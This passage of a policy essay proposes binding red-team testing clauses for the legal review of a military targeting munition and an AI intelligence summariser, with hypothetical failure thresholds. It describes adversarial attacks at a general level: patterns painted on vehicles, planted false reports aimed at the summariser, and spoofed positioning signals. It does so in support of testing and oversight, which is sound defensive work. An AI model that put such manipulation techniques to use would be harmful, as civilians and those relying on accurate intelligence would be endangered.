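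It is also unclear how far the Pentagon may have the model altered. The Intercept obtained a contract document that called for testing and refining special models with "minimal refusal rates" (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). OpenAI says it rejected that wording and that the document was an earlier draft. The Pentagon's lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The department says the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. If the military does receive a model that refuses less, OpenAI's published red-team results for its commercial models will not cover it, and the Pentagon will need its own results.

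Outsiders know little about what the companies learn once their models are in use. The February contract with OpenAI has a section on system oversight, but the government redacted all of it. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) found no such section in the documents the outlet had received on Google and xAI, though the outlet was still waiting for their classified-network contracts. A company that never hears about failures in the field cannot correct them or warn other users.

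The 2025 agreements provide for an exchange of information before use. The Pentagon may brief the four companies on missions and threats and give them benchmark datasets for military tasks. In return, the companies brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and forecast the risks of future models. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products. She wants independent assessments instead.

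Khlaaf's objection is strong where the company's forecast is the only evidence, but an independent red team could also use a briefing on known weaknesses to decide where to start. A less obvious risk is that developers may tune their models to the shared datasets. The Pentagon would therefore need independent test data for these models too, made up of military tasks that no supplier has seen.

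## Writing a testing requirement that a reviewer can use

A red-teaming protocol has legal effect only if a ministry writes it into binding rules. The ministry's weapons review regulation can forbid the reviewer to approve a targeting system without a red team's report. Its purchase contract can require the supplier to give the red team access. The approval can list the conditions the team tested, so that a commander who uses the system outside them has no approval to rely on.

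Some financial companies in the European Union already work under a rule of this kind. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out which companies must undergo "threat-led penetration testing", in which a red team imitates real attackers, and how the testers must proceed. A supervising authority must approve the attack plan before testing starts. There seems to be no public equivalent for weapons, but a ministry could write one in about ten clauses.

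### What the published proposals leave open

Two international proposals cover much of what a testing requirement should include, but they set no numbers. One of them, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), names no author. According to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a group of American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed it in December 2024 after nearly two years of unofficial talks. The proposal is not binding on any government, but it shows that experts from rival states can agree on how to test military AI.

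Several of its 22 practices would help a weapons reviewer. Under these practices, testers should work in conditions as close as possible to real use and repeat their tests before a system moves to a different environment. They should design tests so that lawyers can judge compliance with the law of armed conflict. Red teams should attack the logic of a system's design before deployment. However, the practices do not specify how long a red team should work, what access it needs or what result should stop a deployment. CNAS's summary mentions independent red teams, but the practice on red teams does not require independence, so a one-week exercise by the supplier's own staff would satisfy it.

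The other proposal is *Responsible by Design* (2025), from the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Dutch foreign ministry launched in 2023. The report recommends that states test military AI as robustly as other safety-critical systems, publish their testing standards and continue legal audits after fielding. It warns that Article 36 reviews alone may not be enough because companies now develop so much military technology, so it wants states to use procurement to make suppliers show early that they have reduced the risks. This is probably its most useful recommendation, since a reviewer cannot assess results that the contract lets the supplier withhold. But the report discusses enemy manipulation mainly in connection with data and documentation, and gives no detail on how to test for it.

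A ministry cannot take the missing numbers from the Pentagon either. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, the Pentagon lacks standard, comprehensive safety benchmarks for AI, especially for open-ended uses such as summarising.

### From a legal rule to a countable failure

The draft clauses below apply to the munition and the headquarters summariser. All their numbers are hypothetical.

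> Clause 1. The test plan lists the legal rule behind each test. For the munition, the rules are distinction and the ban on indiscriminate attacks. For the summariser, the rule is the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target.

Without this clause, testers may measure whatever is easiest, such as how fluently the summariser writes, and leave the lawyer with nothing to apply. The next clause turns each rule into an event that testers can count. Majumdar and colleagues advise organisations to decide what a system must never do as well as what it should do, because this often reveals unnoticed assumptions.

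> Clause 2. The munition fails if it begins a dive at a civilian vehicle. The summariser fails if a summary leaves out a source report of civilians near the target, or presents a single-source claim as established fact. The defence minister sets the highest acceptable failure rates before testing starts. The munition may fail on at most 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles without enemy interference, and at most 1 in 100 under each enemy countermeasure. The summariser may fail on at most 1 in 100 sets of reports.

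Under this definition, a munition that overlooks a camouflaged lorry has not failed, and testers record such misses in a separate column.

A minister, not the supplier or the testers, chooses the numbers in the clause. Khlaaf and West (2025) explain why this matters in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, drawing on the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who held that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk and elected representatives and regulators should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly equal to the everyday risks that people already accept. Because he stated the limit as a figure, anyone could see it and dispute it. Likewise, members of parliament can question a minister who has signed "1 in 100". The reviewer must still refuse the weapon if the law requires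 it, whatever number the minister has signed.

### The enemy's means and the red team's

> Clause 3. Testers assume that the enemy has recovered a working munition and can run its recogniser. The enemy can paint or cover any vehicle, civilian or military, spending up to €500 and two hours on each. Against the summariser, the enemy controls two informants, can send 20 messages a week over channels that the army intercepts, and can practise on a commercial model from the same family, but it never sees the summaries.

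The intelligence service should write this clause, because a programme office that is behind schedule might assume a weak enemy. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly requires companies that sign it to test their models with methods that match the abilities of likely misusers and the way people will use the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). But the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers only models, so a threat model for the summariser must also include the informants, the intercepted channels and the officer who reads the result.

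> Clause 4. Each red team has at least 12 weeks, a budget of €400,000 and full access to the software, including the model's parameters. It reports separately which of its attacks need more access than the enemy has under clause 3.

Twelve weeks is also the shortest period of active attack that the European Commission allows in its tests of financial companies, and it would be hard for an army to justify a shorter one for a weapon. An enemy intelligence service could still spend far more time and money than any red team. Full access partly makes up for this, because a team that can read the model's parameters can find in weeks what an outsider might need months to discover. If the supplier of a commercial model refuses to share the parameters, the contract should at least let the team see the model's scores and switch off its filters one at a time.

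The separate list in the second sentence identifies attacks that the assumed enemy could not carry out, so reviewers can judge the weapon fairly.

### Searching first and counting afterwards

> Clause 5. The search lasts at least 12 weeks and ends only when three weeks have passed without a new kind of working attack. If new kinds are still appearing in week 26, the version fails. Testers then measure the best attack of each kind in 299 new trials. Nobody changes the number of trials after seeing a result.

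Searching for failures and counting them need different stopping rules. A longer search can only make it harder for the weapon to pass, because the team has more time to find failures, but extending a count after a failure gives the weapon another chance to pass. In the EU's financial tests, the parties agree on when the active phase should end. That may suit a bank that wants to learn from the exercise, but the office buying a weapon wants it to pass and should have no say in when the attacks stop.

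The new trials are needed because the best of 50 attacks may have looked good partly by luck. They also give the reviewer a success rate for each attack, which a search alone does not. If an attack never works in 299 independent trials, its success rate is probably below 1 in 100, the limit in clause 2.

For the summariser, one trial should consist of several summaries of the same set of reports and count as a failure if any summary fails. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, warn that an attack success rate is specific to one session and that auditors may be unable to reproduce it. They also want attacks to fit the system's field, so testers of a banking chatbot, for example, would ask about banking. The summariser's red team would therefore write false reports that resemble those the army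 receives in the region, with the same misspellings and place names.

> Clause 6. Two red teams work separately. Neither belongs to the supplier or the office buying the system, and their pay does not depend on the result. Before the search begins, each team must find a weakness that the ministry has planted in a copy of the system. The teams send their reports directly to the reviewer.

The planted weakness checks the test team's ability, since a team that misses it may also miss real ones. The team must report directly to the reviewer so that a programme office cannot soften the findings first.

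### Turning gaps in coverage into limits on use

Even an extensive test programme will leave most conditions untested. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components. Regan and Davidovic (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, call the range of scenarios to test "immense, if not infinite". A requirement for full coverage would therefore either forbid every such system or encourage testers to exaggerate how much they had tested. A better requirement would make testers state the gaps in their testing and would attach a consequence to each one.

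> Clause 7. The test report gives the number of trials for each kind of terrain, weather, light, language and countermeasure that the forces expect to meet, alone and in combination. It marks those without trials as untested.

> Clause 8. Forces may not use the system in an untested condition unless the reviewer sets a safeguard for it. If a result does not meet the limit in clause 2, the reviewer restricts the place, time or target. The user must be able to check every restriction beforehand. After each strike, an analyst outside the unit views the video before the unit launches another munition in the same area. If the analyst cannot confirm a military target, the unit stops using the munition there.

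The following table shows how hypothetical results would lead to limits.

| Condition | Hypothetical result | Limit on use |
|---|---|---|
| Munition over farmland, dry daylight | No failures with 2,995 civilian vehicles | None |
| Munition over farmland, in rain | No failures with 299 civilian vehicles | Only if a drone has seen no civilian traffic in the past hour |
| Munition over a town | Untested | Forbidden |
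| Munition near buses with a printed pattern | Dives at the bus in 31 of 299 passes | Forbidden within 2 kilometres of a road open to buses |
| Summariser, reports in English | No failures in 299 sets | None |
| Summariser, reports in Arabic | Untested | A linguist reads the original reports |
| Summariser, one false report in the set | Fails in 12 of 299 sets | The officer reads every source report about the building |
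| Officer with less than ten minutes | Untested | No approval based on the summary |

The munition did not fail in any of its 299 trials in the rain, but that result supports only a claim that it fails less than 1 time in 100. The minister's limit without interference is 1 in 1,000. The restriction on civilian traffic makes up for the weaker evidence, and the reviewer can lift the restriction if the army later films enough civilian vehicles in the rain.

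The row on Arabic reflects a known weakness. Khlaaf and West describe evidence that general-purpose models handle Arabic poorly, and report that Israeli forces nonetheless used such models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations. They add that errors accumulate when one AI system feeds another. If transcription, translation and summarising each preserve a mention of civilians 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the final summary will include that mention only about 86 per cent of the time. Testers should therefore start with the original recording, not a clean translation.

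Regan and Davidovic favour a similar approach, in which forces first receive only the functions that have passed, then gradually gain permission for riskier unsupervised tasks, much as hospitals treat junior doctors. Software can enforce some of the limits. GC REAIM describes enveloping, a technique inspired by aviation safety that prevents a system from acting outside boundaries people have set. For example, the software could stop the munition from arming over a town on its map. An enemy might send false satellite positioning signals to defeat this limit, so the red team has to attack the boundary as well as the recogniser.

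Limits of this kind deal well with gaps in terrain, weather and language, because a commander can avoid a town or wait for the rain to stop. They work less well against new enemy tactics, which could appear anywhere the weapon is used. The video check at the end of clause 8 is meant for this case. Suppose a new pattern makes the munition strike marked buses nine times in ten, and the unit plans to launch 20 munitions among them. Without the check, the unit can expect to hit about 18 buses. With it, if the analyst recognises half of the mistaken strikes, the unit can expect to hit about two before it stops. Hitting two buses full of civilians would still be a disaster, and waiting for the check between launches would make the munition much less useful in a fast battle.

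### When an approval lapses

> Clause 9. The ministry retests the system after any change to the model, its filters or its instructions, before the system moves to a new region or receives a new kind of target or source, and when the enemy uses a countermeasure that the test report does not list. For a small software change, one red team has five days and testers repeat all earlier attacks. Until the reviewer approves the new version, forces keep using the old version under its old limits. If a new countermeasure endangers civilians, forces stop using the system wherever the enemy has used that countermeasure. The munition may not learn in the field.

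The most important part of this clause is what it requires until the new test is finished. A trigger that only started a new test would let forces keep using a system they had reason to distrust. The clause also gives a change in the enemy's behaviour the same weight as a change in the software, which Directive 3000.09 arguably does not do when the weapon stays the same.

The clause would not work if the munition's software learned in the field, because the software would keep changing and no test result would describe the current version. The model practices require special care with such learning rather than banning it, and warn that it can put a system into untested states and expose it to cyberattacks.

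GC REAIM would add changes in the law to the list of triggers, since courts may reinterpret a rule or states may ratify a new treaty. This is sensible, although a new legal opinion on the existing results would often be enough.

> Clause 10. While the system is in service, the ministry keeps every version of the software, including those that failed, the test data, a record of every successful attack, and the name of the official who accepted each remaining risk. Units record every use, including those without incident, and report any suspected harm to civilians within two days.

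The two-day deadline comes from the EU's code of practice, which applies it to serious incidents affecting critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Companies that sign the code must also submit a safety report before they release a model and update the report as risks change.

GC REAIM recommends similar records, including model settings, software patches and the points at which people intervened. It finds that the short "model cards" companies publish about their models are not sufficient for military use, partly because military models must withstand deception and electronic warfare. Records are useful only if somebody acts on them. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming is only for show unless an organisation follows up each finding, fixes the most serious ones and checks that the fixes have not caused new problems.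 Clause 10 therefore requires the name of an official for each remaining risk.

### Three possible conclusions

Given the results in the table, the reviewer would approve both systems with limits. The munition could be used only in daylight, against vehicles on farmland at least 2 kilometres from any road open to buses. In rain, the unit would first need an hour of drone observation. Users of the summariser would have to spend ten minutes on each decision and read the sources about the building. The reviewer might also exclude strikes on homes, where overlooking a family would do the most harm.

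Approval without such restrictions would require test results that met the minister's limits in every condition in which the army planned to use the system. Even then, the approval would cover only the countermeasures in the test report, and clause 9 would still apply.

The reviewer should refuse the munition if the printed pattern worked on ordinary cars in 270 of 299 passes. The enemy could put the pattern on any car, and an operator several kilometres away could not tell which cars carried it. Only a ban on use near civilian traffic would help, and that might leave the munition with no realistic role. The reviewer should refuse the summariser if officers overlooked the missing civilians even with the source reports in front of them, because the main safeguard would have failed.

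*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) explains that reviewers can list corrective actions that would allow a rejected weapon to pass a later review. For the munition, the reviewer might suggest adding an infrared camera and requiring both cameras to identify a military vehicle before a dive.

### Borrowing the safety case

The reviewer may end up with hundreds of pages of results and no obvious way to combine them. Engineers in other fields use an assurance case, which *LLMs as Judges* (2025) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use. The main claim rests on smaller claims, each supported by evidence. Standards that promote such cases include DO-178C for aircraft software and ISO 26262 for cars. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case. Nuclear engineering adds a numerical threshold that the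 argument must show the system meets.

The main claim for the munition might be that the army can lawfully use it over farmland by day, within the limits. Supporting claims would cover errors with ordinary vehicles and each known countermeasure. Another claim, that soldiers can recognise and follow the limits, would need evidence from an exercise, because a red team that works only on the software cannot provide it.

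A well-known weakness of safety cases is that their authors may collect only evidence that supports the conclusion they want. The usual remedy is to write down "defeaters", claims that would undermine the argument if true, and then answer them. Red teams are well suited to finding defeaters. One example is "An enemy can make the recogniser mistake a bus for a lorry", which the programme must answer with a repair or a limit on the system's use. Finding no more defeaters does not prove the main claim, but the reviewer knows how hard the teams looked.

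*Ethical Assurance* (2021) compares the evidence in such a case with evidence in court, where a fact must be relevant, matter to the outcome and make a claim more or less likely. By that standard, a supplier's results from testing whether its model refuses to help bomb-makers would add almost nothing to the case for the summariser, even if they were accurate.

### Does red teaming fall below defence standards?

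Khlaaf and West would object to much of what such a case might contain. They argue that AI companies have taken over terms such as "safety case" and "red teaming" and weakened their meaning. Traditional testing checks a particular system against set requirements for a particular use. Companies instead probe a general-purpose model for harmful answers, without a defined use or an accepted level of risk. They contrast this with aviation, where regulators certify a specific aircraft design for specific conditions rather than aircraft in general. They conclude that red teaming and tests of general capabilities are a "weak substitute" for established military testing, and that the familiar terms may lead officials to approve systems that only appear safe.

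Khlaaf and West are right on the main point, and the draft clauses reflect it. Clauses 1 and 2 tie every test to a legal rule, a particular system and a threshold that the supplier does not set. The red team's work supplements developmental and operational testing but does not replace either. A ministry that accepted a company's published red-team results in place of its own tests would make the mistake that Khlaaf and West describe.

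They suggest, less convincingly, that what companies call red teaming is probably what traditional testing calls boundary or stress testing, which tries unusual inputs at the edges of what a system should handle. A learned recogniser has no complete specification, so it has no clear edges. The Go program KataGo lost to legal moves that nobody had thought of as unusual. Boundary testing should be part of the programme, but it would probably miss some weaknesses that an opponent finds by deliberate search.

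The clauses do not fully answer the objection about thresholds. Khlaaf and West give safety integrity levels, a scale for systems that protect people from hazards, as an example of a threshold. At the strictest level, a system may fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. The munition's limit of 1 in 100 under attack falls on the border between the two lowest of the four levels. The comparison is rough, because the scale was made for protective equipment, but it shows how modest the draft requirement is. Demonstrating the strictest level would take about 30,000 trials without a failure for each countermeasure, which no army is likely to fly. If a society decided that 1 in 100 was too high, it should refuse the munition rather than try to improve the wording of the clauses.

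### Speed, secrecy and blame

The red-team programme would take at least four months, which many officers would say is too slow. Under clause 5, six kinds of attack would need 1,794 passes, or about 30 days of flying at 60 passes a day, on top of the 12-week search. Four months is short compared with the years that most weapons take to develop, especially if testing starts early. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022), an Australian case study, notes that legal reviews usually come late in procurement, when there is little chance to change the design. A threat model written at the design stage would let engineers take the enemy's paint into account when they choose the munition's sensors.

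Testing also prevents some delays. The Federation of American Scientists warns that without proper benchmarks the Pentagon may buy models that perform badly and then have to revise the contracts at great cost. Callahan (2025) argues in *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI* that testing can help the US military use AI within the law of armed conflict.

For an army that is already under attack and needs the munition next week, the clauses offer only a narrow early approval, perhaps for open ground with no civilian traffic. A rival that skips testing may also gain a temporary advantage. Regan and Davidovic explain how fear of this spreads through what they call the security dilemma. When one state invests in new weapons, others feel less safe and rush to field their own without enough testing. They want states to develop weapons in ways that do not provoke this reaction.

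Competition between rivals does not rule out safety standards. The United States set safety thresholds for nuclear power during the Cold War, as Khlaaf and West note, and GC REAIM cites the 1972 agreement in which Washington and Moscow set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea. But these examples do not show that today's rivals would adopt the same standards, so the clauses only partly answer this objection.

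The model practices recommend that, where national security allows, states publish their standards for legal reviews and their criteria for how rigorous testing must be. A ministry could safely publish the ten clauses without the numbers or the threat model, because any competent enemy already assumes that armies test against camouflage. The list of untested conditions is far more sensitive, since it would show an enemy where to look for weaknesses, but the limits on use have to reach every unit that has the munition. An enemy could also work out the limits by watching. If munitions never strike within 2 kilometres of a bus route, the enemy will park its lorries beside one and put the passengers in greater danger. The clauses do not solve this, but the army can reduce the incentive by keeping other weapons available that it can lawfully use in such places.

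The last objection is that a passed test becomes a legal shield. After a strike on a school bus, the ministry could cite the approval and the commander could blame the ministry. GC REAIM answers that legal duties in armed conflict remain with people and cannot be delegated to a machine. The clauses reinforce this by limiting what the approval covers. A commander cannot rely on it if they launched the munition over a town or kept using it after seeing a new kind of camouflage. But a commander who followed every limit would have a strong argument for having acted reasonably, and in many cases that would be fair.

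The shield is more troubling when a state uses it. Detailed records can work against a ministry, because a red team's successful attack shows that the danger was foreseeable. A cautious ministry therefore has a reason not to look for weaknesses. A voluntary protocol would let it avoid looking, but a binding one would not, provided that someone outside the ministry could check whether it had complied. The clauses do not provide for such a check. Each state would have to pass a law giving parliament, a court or an independent inspector access to the classified records.
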